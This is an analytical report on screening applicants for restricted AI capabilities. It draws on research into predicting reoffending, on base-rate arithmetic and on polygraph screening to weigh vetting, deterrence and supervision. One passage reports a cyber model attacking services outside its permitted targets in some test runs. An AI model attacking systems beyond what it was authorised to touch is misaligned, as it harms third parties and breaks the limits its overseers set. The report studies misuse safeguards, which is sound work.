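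Published work also shows competence and sometimes good conduct. Someone credited in a CVE entry has usually found a flaw and reported it when they could have sold or exploited it. That counts in their favour, and criminals have reason to avoid the publicity. But a person can report one flaw and keep another secret, and an honest professional may have nothing to show because their contracts forbid publication.

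Authorisation separates a penetration test from a crime, so it is close to what the developer most wants to know about. A redacted contract shows that a client once hired the firm to do this work, but the applicant can only promise that someone will approve every future test. When the user later gives the model a target, the model may have no way to check whether the owner has agreed. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the targets a researcher sets, and Riley reports that it attacked forbidden services in 0.07% of test runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. This training helps keep the model from attacking systems outside its assignment, but it doesn't help if the user lies about the assignment, because the victim's system is then one of the permitted targets.

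An applicant's security controls indicate how hard it would be for an outsider to steal their access. Device health, one of OpenAI's trust signals, probably does too, since a compromised device could let someone else use an honest person's account. Developers have good reason to ask about both, but the answers don't establish that an applicant is honest, since a well-organised criminal group could also have excellent security.

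Past account behaviour is direct evidence of conduct, and a user who has repeatedly tried to get malware out of a model is a worse risk than one who hasn't. But a new customer has no history, and a careful attacker can build up a clean one. Honest security professionals can also look suspicious, and OpenAI acknowledged when it launched its programme that its monitoring might affect people doing legitimate security work. An ordinary account's history also can't show how the user would behave with the gated capability, because the account blocks it.

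Nearly every scheme also asks applicants to describe their intended use. A detailed description helps establish need and gives the developer something to compare with later activity, but anyone can invent one. Anthropic prohibits "any request with stated malicious intent" in every tier, which will mostly catch people who carelessly reveal their intent.

These requirements may still keep out some harmful applicants because they take time and money to meet. Someone who would need a year-old company, two certified colleagues and a client reference may give up or switch to an open-weight model. However, the requirements are least likely to deter well-funded attackers, and honest newcomers have to meet them too.

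### Deterring and tracing misuse

Identity checks can also deter misuse without predicting it, because users know that the developer has their names. Some people who would have misused the capability may decide not to apply, and others may apply but use it responsibly.

Identity checks deter misuse only if users believe it could be traced to them and punished. Suppose an approved user thinks an attack has a 50% chance of being noticed, that investigators would then have a 40% chance of connecting it to the account holder, and that punishment would follow half the time. Multiplying these gives a 10% chance of punishment. If a reliable identity check raises the chance of a connection to 80%, the chance of punishment rises to 20%. The check doesn't help anyone notice an attack, so deterrence also depends on the developer keeping and reviewing records. The account holder must also be the person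 using the account, which is one reason to require a physical security key.

The risk of being traced will not deter some people. A hacker working for a hostile government may be beyond the reach of the courts, and someone planning a suicide attack has little to fear from them. Tracing is also more useful after some harms than others. After a cyberattack, a developer could close the account and use its records to tell the victims which flaws the attacker exploited. After the release of a dangerous virus, knowing who was responsible might help investigators, but it would not stop the outbreak.

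Contracts extend deterrence to organisations. Under OpenAI's biology terms, supplying false information is a serious breach, and customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. Most customers also agree to cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if someone breaks the terms using their credentials. A university that could face such a bill has a reason to supervise its researchers. This may be one reason to reserve the most permissive tiers for organisations, which often have more money and reputation to lose than individuals do.

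A scheme that relied mainly on deterrence could ask for less. It would need a verified name, an account tied to that person, and their consent to record-keeping, but not certificates or conference talks. The bug hunter could then have the same access as the bank. Defense Access and Daybreak Blue come close to this for individuals, while the higher tiers also require proof of competence and need.

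Deterrence prevents an uncertain amount of misuse. OpenAI lists identity verification, monitoring and legal attestations among its controls for Daybreak, but gives no estimate of their effect. Where victims can recover, a developer might accept some misuse as long as it can identify the people responsible and cut them off. But if a single incident could kill thousands of people, the developer has to keep harmful applicants out from the start, which requires some way of predicting who they are.

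## How accurately reoffending and violence can be predicted

Courts, prisons and secure psychiatric hospitals have been predicting who will do harm for much longer than AI developers have. Their staff often use a risk assessment instrument, a standard list of questions about a person that produces a score or risk category. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 400 of these exist for violence and offending. Researchers have tested many of them by following people for years after an assessment. AI developers can't yet do the same, because most of their schemes began in 2026.

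### How an instrument is built and scored

An actuarial instrument uses a fixed formula to turn facts about a person into a score. One of the best known is the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG). Its developers studied 618 men from a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario, roughly 31% of whom committed a new violent offence over about seven years. They then searched the men's files for facts that distinguished those who reoffended from those who didn't, and kept 12. These include age at the time of the offence, alcohol problems, earlier failures on conditional release, and a score for psychopathy.

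Each item adds or subtracts about one point for every five percentage points by which the violent reoffending rate of men with that characteristic differed from the average. For example, if 30% of all the men reoffended violently but 45% of those who had once broken the terms of a release did, a broken release would add three points. The total places a person in one of nine categories, each with its own reoffending rate from the original sample. The assessor makes no further judgments after scoring the items. Static-99, an instrument for men convicted of sexual offences, works in much the same way with 10 items.

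The HCR-20 (Historical, Clinical, Risk Management-20) leaves the conclusion to the assessor, an approach called structured professional judgement. Ten of its 20 items concern the past, such as previous violence and employment problems. Five concern the person's present state, such as symptoms and insight, and five concern the circumstances the person will face, such as stress and support. The assessor rates how far each item applies, then weighs them all and calls the risk low, moderate or high. Assessors don't have to add up the ratings, although researchers often do so to calculate an AUC.

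Most instruments combine static factors, which hardly change, with dynamic ones, which might. *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications* (2025) gives age at first offence as a static example and current drug use as a dynamic one.

### What the follow-up studies found

The most cited test is *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012). It combined 73 samples from 13 countries, with 24,847 people (the paper's title gives 24,827), and covered nine common instruments, including VRAG, Static-99 and the HCR-20. The reviewers obtained unpublished figures for 60% of the participants. Over an average of about four years, 23.7% of the participants offended. The reviewers counted everyone rated moderate or high risk as flagged.

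| | Violent offending | Sexual offending | Any offending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 30 | 20 | 23 |
| Typical base rate | 32% | 17% | 28% |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 88% | 41% |
| Specificity | 36% | 34% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 41% | 23% | 52% |
| Share of cleared people who did not offend | 91% | 93% | 76% |

The violence instruments flagged 92% of the people who later became violent, but also 64% of those who didn't. Fewer than half of the people flagged went on to be violent. That share varied widely between samples, from 27% to 60% in the middle half of them.

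Fazel and colleagues point out that these AUCs are similar to those of established heart disease scores that doctors use every day. But a court that overestimates someone's risk of violence may keep them locked up, which is more harmful than the unnecessary pill a doctor may prescribe after overestimating their risk of a heart attack. The reviewers concluded that nobody should decide detention, sentencing or release based on these instruments alone.

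Yang, Wong and Coid (2010) compared nine risk assessment instruments using studies that had tested more than one on the same people. They found the instruments "essentially interchangeable" for predicting violence, and not accurate enough to be the only basis for preventive detention.

Accuracy had not visibly improved a decade later. Ogonah and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of people discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals, covering 36 instruments and 10,460 people. For violent reoffending, the pooled AUC was 0.69 for both VRAG and the second version of the HCR-20, and 0.64 for Static-99. The ten historical items of the HCR-20 scored 0.72 on their own. That estimate comes from only three studies and overlaps with the figure for the whole instrument, but it is no evidence that adding the items on a patient's present state and future circumstances improved the prediction.

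The review rated 49 of the 50 studies as at high risk of bias, largely because they did not check calibration. Only one study did, so there is little evidence that the instruments' stated risks are accurate. 47 of the studies measured reoffending through official records, where a person who attacked someone and was never caught counted as not having reoffended, so to some extent the instruments are predicting who gets caught.

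### Two facts against 137 questions

COMPAS is a commercial instrument that many American courts use. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, the core version of COMPAS uses the answers to 137 questions, including how many of a defendant's friends use illegal drugs, to produce scores from 1 to 10. Scores of 8 or more count as high risk. Equivant, the company that owns COMPAS, keeps the formula secret.

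Dressel and Farid's *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) compared COMPAS to people with no presumed expertise. The 400 participants, recruited online, each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Florida, with facts such as age, sex and criminal record. They guessed whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that their pooled guesses were right 67% of the time and COMPAS 65.2%. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions also reached 67%, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018). About 48% of these defendants were rearrested, so always predicting "no" would have been right 52% of the time.

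The study did not establish that people generally predict as well as formulas. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) noted that the study's design had helped the participants, who saw only a few facts, nearly all relevant, and learned after each guess whether they were right. Judges and parole officers read long, contradictory files and may never find out what happened. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 participants and four sets of cases, varying the feedback, the amount of information and the base rate.

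With the original cases and feedback, people were right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%, which replicated the original result. In the other three sets, people did worse than the instruments. When the task was to predict rearrest for a violent crime, which happened to only 11% of defendants, COMPAS was right 89% of the time. People were right 83% of the time with feedback and 60% without it. They overestimated the danger even though the experimenters had repeatedly told them how rare rearrest was.

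Anyone could have matched the 89% by predicting that no defendant would be rearrested for violence. A fairer comparison is the share of actual reoffenders that each method ranks in the riskier half of the group. In one set of cases where 9% of people reoffended, people who read detailed profiles placed 58% of the reoffenders in that half, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An established instrument, the LSI-R, placed 74% there, and a simple statistical model placed 80%. Extra information improved the model's ranking but hardly improved the people's.

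An employee who reviews applications for a restricted capability works in conditions much closer to Lin and colleagues' harder tests than to the original study. The files are long, harmful applicants are rare, and the reviewer seldom learns whether a decision was right. If reviewers respond as the participants did, they will overestimate the danger applicants pose and rank them poorly.

### Judgement and formulas

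In 1954, long before COMPAS, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or response to treatment. The formulas did at least as well as the clinicians in nearly all of them. In 2000, Grove and colleagues extended the comparison to 136 studies and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in a third to nearly half of the studies, and experts in only 6% to 16%. Experts did worse relative to formulas when they had interviewed the person, which is a reason to be cautious about judging applicants for access by the impression they make in an interview.

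For violence and crime, the best recent comparison is *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025). It pooled 31 studies, with 45,673 judgements, that tested an instrument directly against unaided opinion. The instruments predicted violent, sexual and general offending more accurately, and the result held across populations and settings.

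Researchers disagree about whether actuarial instruments, which use a formula, predict better than structured judgement. *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 118 studies, covering more than 45,000 people convicted of sexual offences, in which actuarial instruments predicted best, followed by structured judgement and then unstructured judgement. Fazel and colleagues found no difference between actuarial and structured-judgement instruments. Both approaches make reviewers consider the same questions about everyone, and a developer can adopt that practice without settling which approach predicts better.

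The 118-study meta-analysis also found that clinicians who adjusted an actuarial score to fit their own view of the case usually made it less accurate. This matters for vetted access because both OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to turn down applicants who meet the published criteria. Meehl accepted that overriding a formula is sometimes right, such as when it predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight but you know he has just broken his leg. A reviewer who discovers that an applicant's supposed employer has never heard of them has similar grounds for an override, but a reviewer who merely dislikes the tone of an application does not. A developer could require reviewers to name the specific fact behind any override.

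These studies don't give developers a formula of their own. The formulas outperformed experts mostly because researchers had fitted them to known outcomes, which developers lack. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that formulas that weight every item equally can still outperform experts, if someone has chosen relevant items. A developer could therefore score applications consistently without knowing the ideal weights. But it would still be guessing which items are relevant, and if it chose an irrelevant one, it would repeat the same mistake for every applicant.

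People can also use a good instrument badly. Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson (2018) found that professionals often did not follow their instruments when deciding how to manage the people they had assessed.

### Why more data has not solved the problem

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, held a competition to test whether modern machine learning with enough data could predict better than these older, simpler instruments. The data covered 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables each, collected from a child's birth to age nine. Teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers kept back some of the answers and used them to score 160 teams.

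The measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, only slightly better than a basic model with four variables. The teams used many different techniques, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. For events that happened to few families, such as eviction, the errors were largest for the families that experienced them.

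*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes rather than six, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The most predictable outcomes included height, weight, household income and whether the parents were married. For the typical outcome, the chosen model's R² was only 0.01 higher than that of a model that used a single fact.

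These results can't be converted directly into AUCs, because rare yes-or-no events tend to produce a low R² even when a model ranks people reasonably well. The survey was also small by the standards of machine learning, and its last data came six years before the outcome. Cantrell and colleagues note that larger datasets and newer methods might do better. Still, the studies make it seem unlikely that a developer could predict misuse accurately just by collecting more information about each applicant.

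To find out why the predictions had failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. The best model predicted that one boy would get good grades. But nobody could have known when he was nine that, in the term that counted, he would be attending an online school from the basement, where he played video games. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

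Lundberg and colleagues divide the error of any prediction into two parts. If Y is the outcome, X is everything the predictor knows about a person, and f(X) is the prediction, then:

expected squared error = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The last term is learning error, the distance between the prediction and the true average for people who look identical on paper. More cases or a better model can reduce it. The term before it is irreducible error, the variation among those people, which no model can reduce without new facts. But adding facts makes learning harder, because the more detail a model uses, the fewer people in its data match any given person. Shorter forecasts are easier because less can happen in between, so a developer that approves someone for three months and then reassesses them has an easier task than a parole board that must predict years ahead.

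### From a group's rate to one person

Suppose that 40 of the 100 people in a risk category reoffended. Hart, Michie and Cooke argued in 2007 that instruments such as VRAG and Static-99 can't support the claim that a new person in that category has a 40% risk. They calculated the margin of error for each category's rate, then calculated it for a single person by putting a sample size of one into the same formula. They concluded that the individual margins were so wide that the estimates were "virtually meaningless".

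With the numbers above, their method gives a 95% interval of about 31% to 50% for the category and about 4% to 92% for one person. On this view, an assessor who testifies that a defendant has a 40% risk knows almost nothing about that defendant's risk.

In 2015 the statisticians Peter Imrey and Philip Dawid replied that the argument was seriously mistaken and would count against almost any kind of statistical risk prediction. The formula describes how precisely a sample establishes a group's rate. Setting the sample size to one gives the precision you would have after observing only one person, but the assessor has observed 100. The method also produces strange results, such as an individual interval of 0% to about 80% for a category in which 1% of people reoffended, however many thousands of people the researchers had followed.

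Imrey and Dawid were right about the mathematics, but Hart, Michie and Cooke's general worry doesn't depend on the mathematics. If exactly 40% of people with the same known facts will reoffend, 40% is the best possible estimate for each of them, but it is still a poor guide to what any one of them will do. This remaining uncertainty is the irreducible error in Lundberg and colleagues' equation. Fazel and colleagues accordingly say the instruments can only roughly sort people into groups and can't safely determine an individual's prognosis.

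A person's estimated risk also depends on which group they are placed in. A 22-year-old penetration tester whose company is less than two years old could be grouped by age, by occupation or by the age of the company. Each group has its own rate of misuse, so each would give a different risk for the same person. Prison services have measured rates for the groups they use, but AI developers have none. Getting an accurate rate for the group is therefore a more pressing problem for developers than deciding what that rate means for an individual.

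### Terrorism and extremist violence

A person who would use an AI model to build a biological weapon, the kind of misuse that worries developers most, has more in common with a terrorist than with someone who commits an assault after leaving hospital. Instruments for assessing extremism, such as VERA-2R and TRAP-18, rely on structured judgement about factors including ideology, grievances and contact with violent groups, because there have been too few attackers to build a formula like VRAG's.

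The instruments for assessing terrorism risk, which are the most relevant to catastrophic misuse, have had little testing. Those with the best-tested accuracy predict common violence by known offenders. *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence* (2024) looked for evidence that risk instruments reduce violence and had to rely on an earlier review by Viljoen, Cochrane and Jonnson of 12 studies, which covered 7,350 patients and offenders in general. Seven of those studies found no effect, four found less violence or offending, and one had mixed results. Even a clear benefit would not have shown that anyone can identify a future terrorist.

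### What carries over to AI users

The facts that best predict reoffending are mostly unavailable for AI users. Dressel and Farid's formula uses a person's age and number of previous convictions. Most penetration testers and biologists presumably have no convictions, so the formula could distinguish them only by age, and a developer using it would treat young applicants as dangerous. An applicant's account history may be the closest substitute for a criminal record, but new customers don't have one and careful attackers can keep theirs clean.

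The accuracy figures also come from unusual populations. *Ethical and legal considerations of artificial intelligence applications* notes that researchers have tested violence instruments mainly on offenders and patients in secure hospitals, and much less on the general public. Nearly everyone in the VRAG sample had already done something serious. An instrument that can distinguish degrees of danger in such a group might not work among security professionals, whose histories are much more alike.

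AI developers would also have few cases of serious misuse to learn from. Patients discharged from secure psychiatric hospitals commit about 3 to 4.5 violent offences per 100 people each year, according to *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (2026). The sample used to develop VRAG included about 190 violent reoffenders. If one in 10,000 approved users committed serious misuse, an AI developer would have to approve 1.9 million people and detect every incident to collect 190 examples. Nobody would be willing to wait for even a few examples of a catastrophic harm.

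Applicants also have more control over the evidence. Police and hospitals compiled most of the files behind VRAG, and a man can't change his childhood or his convictions, but applicants for access choose what to submit. Cantrell and colleagues cite a study in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a huge government register did, largely because the survey asked people whether they intended to have children. Stated intentions can be very informative when people have no reason to lie about them, but an applicant who intends harm has a strong reason to lie.

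Common, less severe misuse should be easier to predict. If a developer regularly catches approved users scanning systems without permission, it will eventually have enough cases to test which facts about applicants predicted the behaviour. A short scoring rule based on a few verified facts might then be about as accurate as the criminal justice instruments, though it would be little help in predicting who would build a weapon.

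A more hopeful argument for vetted access is that a parole board needs to know who is dangerous enough to keep in prison, while a developer only has to find enough safe people and can refuse everyone else without locking anyone up. Risk instruments look much better at finding safe people. Of the people the violence instruments rated low risk, 91% did not become violent. Fazel and colleagues suggest using the instruments to screen out low-risk people, and they calculate that a hospital could discharge ten people rated low risk before one committed a violent act.

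Much of that success comes from the base rate. In the typical violence sample, 68% of people did not become violent, so a hospital that released everyone would have been right 68% of the time. The instruments raised this substantially, to 91%. For sexual offending, they raised it from 83% to 93%, less than half the gain for violence. For offending of any kind, they raised it only from about 72% to 76%.

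The figure becomes more misleading as the harm becomes rarer. The table below compares the violence instruments with tossing a coin to decide whom to clear, assuming that the instruments' sensitivity stays at 92% and their specificity at 36% in other populations.

| Harmful people in the population | Harmless among those the instrument clears | Harmless among those a coin clears |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 90.5% | 68% |
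| 10% | 97.6% | 90% |
| 1% | 99.8% | 99% |

If one applicant in 100 is harmful, a developer that approved applicants at random could truthfully report that about 99% of its approved users are harmless. The instrument does better than random selection. Among the people it clears, the harmful share falls from 1% to about 0.2%, which would be well worth having if the harm were grave. But it clears only about 36% of applicants and turns away nearly two-thirds of the harmless ones. That might be tolerable for a capability that only a few laboratories need, but it would defeat the purpose of a cyber programme meant to get tools to as many defenders as possible.

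It is unknown whether a developer could match even this performance, since these instruments used criminal records. To judge a check, a developer also has to compare the users it approves with the people who would have been approved without it, rather than only looking at how few approved users cause harm. That comparison requires some estimate of how many harmful people apply.

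## Calculating the errors when harmful applicants are rare

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 100,000 people apply for a gated capability and 20 of them are harmful. The developer has a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which makes it far better than the violence instruments. The developer refuses everyone the test flags and approves everyone else.

| | Flagged and refused | Cleared and approved | Total |
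|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful applicants | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless applicants | 4,999 | 94,981 | 99,980 |
| Total | 5,017 | 94,983 | 100,000 |

Only 18 of the 5,017 flagged applicants, or 0.36%, are harmful. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 47% of those flagged were harmful, even though the test was less accurate, because the base rate was 500 times higher.

Developers expect to make both kinds of error. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* describes the programme's checks as "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". Anthropic expects to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*.

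### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how a test result should change an estimate of risk. Let p be the base rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The chance that a random applicant is harmful and gets flagged is p × Se. The chance that a random applicant is harmless and gets flagged anyway is (1 − p) × (1 − Sp). The positive predictive value is the first of these as a share of the two together:

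PPV = p × Se / [p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)]

With the numbers above, this is 0.00018 / (0.00018 + 0.04999), or 0.36%. Most of the denominator comes from harmless applicants. For a flagged applicant to be more likely harmful than not, the test would have to clear more than 99.98% of harmless applicants, instead of 95%.

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. Before the test, the odds that an applicant is harmful are about 1 to 5,000. The test flags 90% of harmful applicants and 5% of harmless ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 18, to about 1 to 278. It clears 10% of harmful applicants and 95% of harmless ones, so a clearance divides the odds by 9.5, to about 1 to 47,500. Screening therefore lowers the chance that an approved user is harmful from 20 in 100,000 to about 2 in 100,000.

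Two harmful approvals is an average, and the actual number could be, for example, zero or five. If the test has an independent 10% chance of missing each of the 20 harmful applicants, the chance that it catches them all is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The developer therefore has about an 88% chance of approving at least one.

### When a good test does worse than no test

In *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, Meehl and Rosen (1955) argued that a psychological test should be compared with the accuracy a psychologist could achieve from the base rate alone. A test can distinguish two groups well and still produce more wrong decisions than treating everyone as a member of the larger group.

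In the illustration, a developer that approved all 100,000 applicants without testing them would make 20 mistakes and be right 99.98% of the time. With the test, it makes 5,001 mistakes and is right 95% of the time. A test reduces total mistakes only if it produces more true flags than false ones. With this sensitivity and specificity, that would require more than about 5.3% of applicants to be harmful.

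This comparison treats refusing a harmless security researcher as being as bad as approving someone who will attack a hospital. Few people would accept that, so vetting for rare harms could still be justified despite Meehl and Rosen's point. But their point does show that being right 95% or 99% of the time doesn't by itself justify a vetting process.

Governments faced the same problem with lie detectors. The US Department of Energy used polygraph tests, which record heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, to screen employees for espionage and sabotage. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) calculated what would happen if an agency tested 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed an accuracy index (equivalent to an AUC) of 0.90. This was generous, since the median in its laboratory data was 0.86 and the Council expected real screening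 to be less accurate than tests about a specific incident.

| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Spies among those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

The strict setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but passes eight of the ten spies. Passing everyone without a test would be correct for 99.9%. The National Research Council pointed out that with the sensitive setting, an agency would have to stall the careers of many loyal employees or pay to investigate them all. It concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

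The council advised any agency that uses the polygraph to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Doctors often do the same, following a cheap, imperfect test with a more accurate one. The council knew of no more accurate test for deception that could follow the polygraph.

A developer could give the 5,017 flagged applicants a second test, equally accurate but based on different evidence, and refuse only those who fail both. The number of harmless people refused would drop from 4,999 to about 250. But the second test would also clear about two of the 18 harmful applicants the first test caught, so the average number of harmful approvals would rise from 2 to 3.8. If the developer instead required everyone to pass both tests, harmful approvals would fall to 0.2 on average, but the number of harmless people refused would rise to about 9,750.

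Both results assume that the tests make unrelated mistakes. Often they will make the same ones, because a fake employer that satisfies the first reviewer will probably satisfy the second. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine screening methods but found no serious investigation of how well this works. It also warned that spies have the strongest incentive to learn how to beat the polygraph. Likewise, a vetting test that catches 90% of harmful applicants overall may catch a much smaller share of the well-resourced ones.

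### A rule for approving applicants

To decide whom to approve, a developer has to weigh the two kinds of error against each other. Let q be the probability that an applicant is harmful, given everything the developer knows. Let B be the benefit of approving a harmless applicant and H the expected harm from approving a harmful one. If refusing an applicant counts as zero, the average value of approving one is:

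(1 − q) × B − q × H

This is positive when q × (B + H) is less than B, so the developer should approve when:

q < B / (B + H)

B and H both measure the difference that approval makes. B is small for a defender who could do nearly as well with the public model, and H is small for an attacker who could do the same damage with an open-weight model, even if that damage is terrible. B should also include benefits to other people, such as the users of software that a researcher repairs.

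If B is $10,000 and H is $1 billion, the limit is about 1 in 100,000. About 2 in 100,000 cleared applicants are harmful, which exceeds the limit. Each approval brings about $10,000 in benefit and $21,000 in expected harm. Across the programme, the benefit is $950 million and the harm is $2 billion. A developer following the rule would refuse everyone, including the 94,981 harmless people who passed.

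Now suppose the developer supervises approved users and can stop an attack early, which reduces H to $100 million. The limit rises to about 1 in 10,000, and the risk from cleared applicants is well below it. The benefit is still about $950 million, and the expected harm falls to $200 million. The risk from untested applicants is 1 in 5,000, which is still above the limit, so with these numbers the developer needs both vetting and supervision.

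Flagged applicants also fail because their risk is about 36 times the limit, even though more than 99.6% of them are harmless. Refusing them turns away 4,999 people who would have done nothing wrong and gives up $50 million in benefit, but it prevents $1.8 billion in expected harm. A test can therefore still be worth using even if it does worse than no test by Meehl and Rosen's count.

Under this rule, the test can change a decision only if H is between about $2.8 million and about $475 million. Below that range, the developer should approve even the applicants the test flags, and above it, the developer should refuse even those the test clears. A more accurate test would widen the range in both directions.

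### Changing the assumptions

The next table starts from the supervised version of the illustration, where H is $100 million, and changes one assumption at a time. Risks and limits are per 100,000 people.

| Change | Risk per approved user | Limit | Approve cleared applicants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 10 | Yes |
| 2 harmful applicants, not 20 | 0.2 | 10 | Yes |
| 200 harmful applicants, not 20 | 21 | 10 | No |
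| Sensitivity of 99% | 0.2 | 10 | Yes |
| Sensitivity of 50% | 10.5 | 10 | No, narrowly |
| Specificity of 70% | 2.9 | 10 | Yes |
| Benefit of $1,000 | 2.1 | 1 | No |
| Harm of $1 billion | 2.1 | 1 | No |

The risk per approved user is almost exactly proportional to the number of harmful applicants and to the share of them that the test misses. Specificity hardly affects it. If specificity drops from 95% to 70%, approved users remain almost as safe, but the developer refuses 29,994 harmless people instead of 4,999. A developer that looked only at how its approved users behaved could completely overlook this increase in refusals.

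With only two harmful applicants, the average person in the pool is safe enough to approve without any test. The test is still worth running if it costs little, because flagged applicants would have a risk of 36 in 100,000, above the limit of 10. Refusing them would give up $50 million in benefit to prevent $180 million in harm.

Better testing would fix some of the failures. At $1 billion of harm, cleared applicants would pass if the test's sensitivity rose from 90% to a little over 95%. They would also pass if the developer required everyone to pass two tests whose mistakes were truly unrelated, which would reduce the risk to about 0.2 in 100,000.

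The benefit also varies from one applicant to another. If giving access to the maintainer of a popular web browser is worth $1 million, the limit at $1 billion of harm is about 1 in 1,000, and the developer could approve the maintainer on the base rate alone. A student who would gain $100 from the same access would face a limit of 1 in 10 million, and so could pass every check and still be refused. This is a reason to admit large software makers first, even if their staff are no more honest than anyone else.

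### When one approval could be a catastrophe

The approval rule gives the same result for an average of two harmful approvals whether they come steadily or all at once. Suppose the 20 harmful applicants belong to one group and share a trick with a 10% chance of beating the test. The developer then has a 90% chance of approving none of them and a 10% chance of approving all 20. The average is still two, and B, H and the limit are unchanged. The difference may not matter much if the harms are separate thefts, but it matters a great deal if 20 people with the same plan could do something together that two could not.

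The average harm, H, can depend almost entirely on how often a rare catastrophe occurs. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 harmful approvals each cause $10 million of damage and the other causes $1 trillion. H is then about $1.01 billion, nearly all of it from the one catastrophe, and the developer should refuse everyone. If the catastrophe instead happens in one out of 10,000 harmful approvals, H is about $110 million and the developer should approve everyone the test clears. The developer couldn't learn from experience which situation it was in, because in both, the first few hundred incidents would probably each cause $10 million of damage.

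Some losses are also too large to offset. A society can't make up for an engineered pandemic with the years in which none occurs, the way an insurer covers bad years with premiums from good ones. A developer might therefore cap the chance of approving anyone who would cause a catastrophe, and weigh benefits against harms only when the chance is below that cap. With 20 such applicants, keeping the chance under 1% would require a test that catches each of them at least 99.95% of the time.

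A ceiling does not account for the harm that refusals can cause. A low enough ceiling would justify refusing every applicant, including people working on vaccines or repairing hospital software, and refusing them could make a catastrophe more likely. A developer that sets a ceiling therefore has to count the dangers of refusing people as well as the dangers of approving them.

A ceiling gives a developer a reason to keep its programme small, because the chance of at least one harmful approval grows with the number of applicants. At the same base rate, that chance would be about 2% with 1,000 applicants and 10% with 5,000. The approval rule gives no such reason, because if one cleared applicant is worth approving, so are the other 94,982.

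Some real programmes may be closer to those sizes than to 100,000. In April 2026 OpenAI was expanding its cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. About 200 organisations were due to have access to Mythos in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). However, an organisation may have dozens of users, so the total could be many thousands.

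### How common harmful applicants are

All of these results depend on the base rate of harmful applicants. The best available evidence about that rate comes from bans and threat reports, which mostly concern people with ordinary accounts, who never applied for access.

The largest figures, which count banned accounts, are the least informative. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans between January and June 2026. Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts in the previous six months and, according to *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025. An almost eightfold rise in half a year is unlikely to mean that eight times as many people wanted to do harm. The bans cover any breach of policy, including using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it. Some bans were also mistakes, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of them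 after 398,000 appeals.

Counting accounts could also overstate or understate the number of harmful people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes 5,380 fraudulent accounts that one Chinese AI company, Moonshot, used to pass its customers' requests to Claude. A group in Russia writing software for attack drones had nine accounts and used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. A single account that produced a grant application for research on poxviruses turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

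A narrower count is more useful for cybersecurity. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. Anthropic banned more than that, because the analysis covered only accounts with enough detail to classify. But not all 832 would count as harmful applicants, since many may never have been able to do serious damage. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. OpenAI reports its cases by network, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) gives a total of more than 40 since February 2024, including scams and propaganda as well as hacking.

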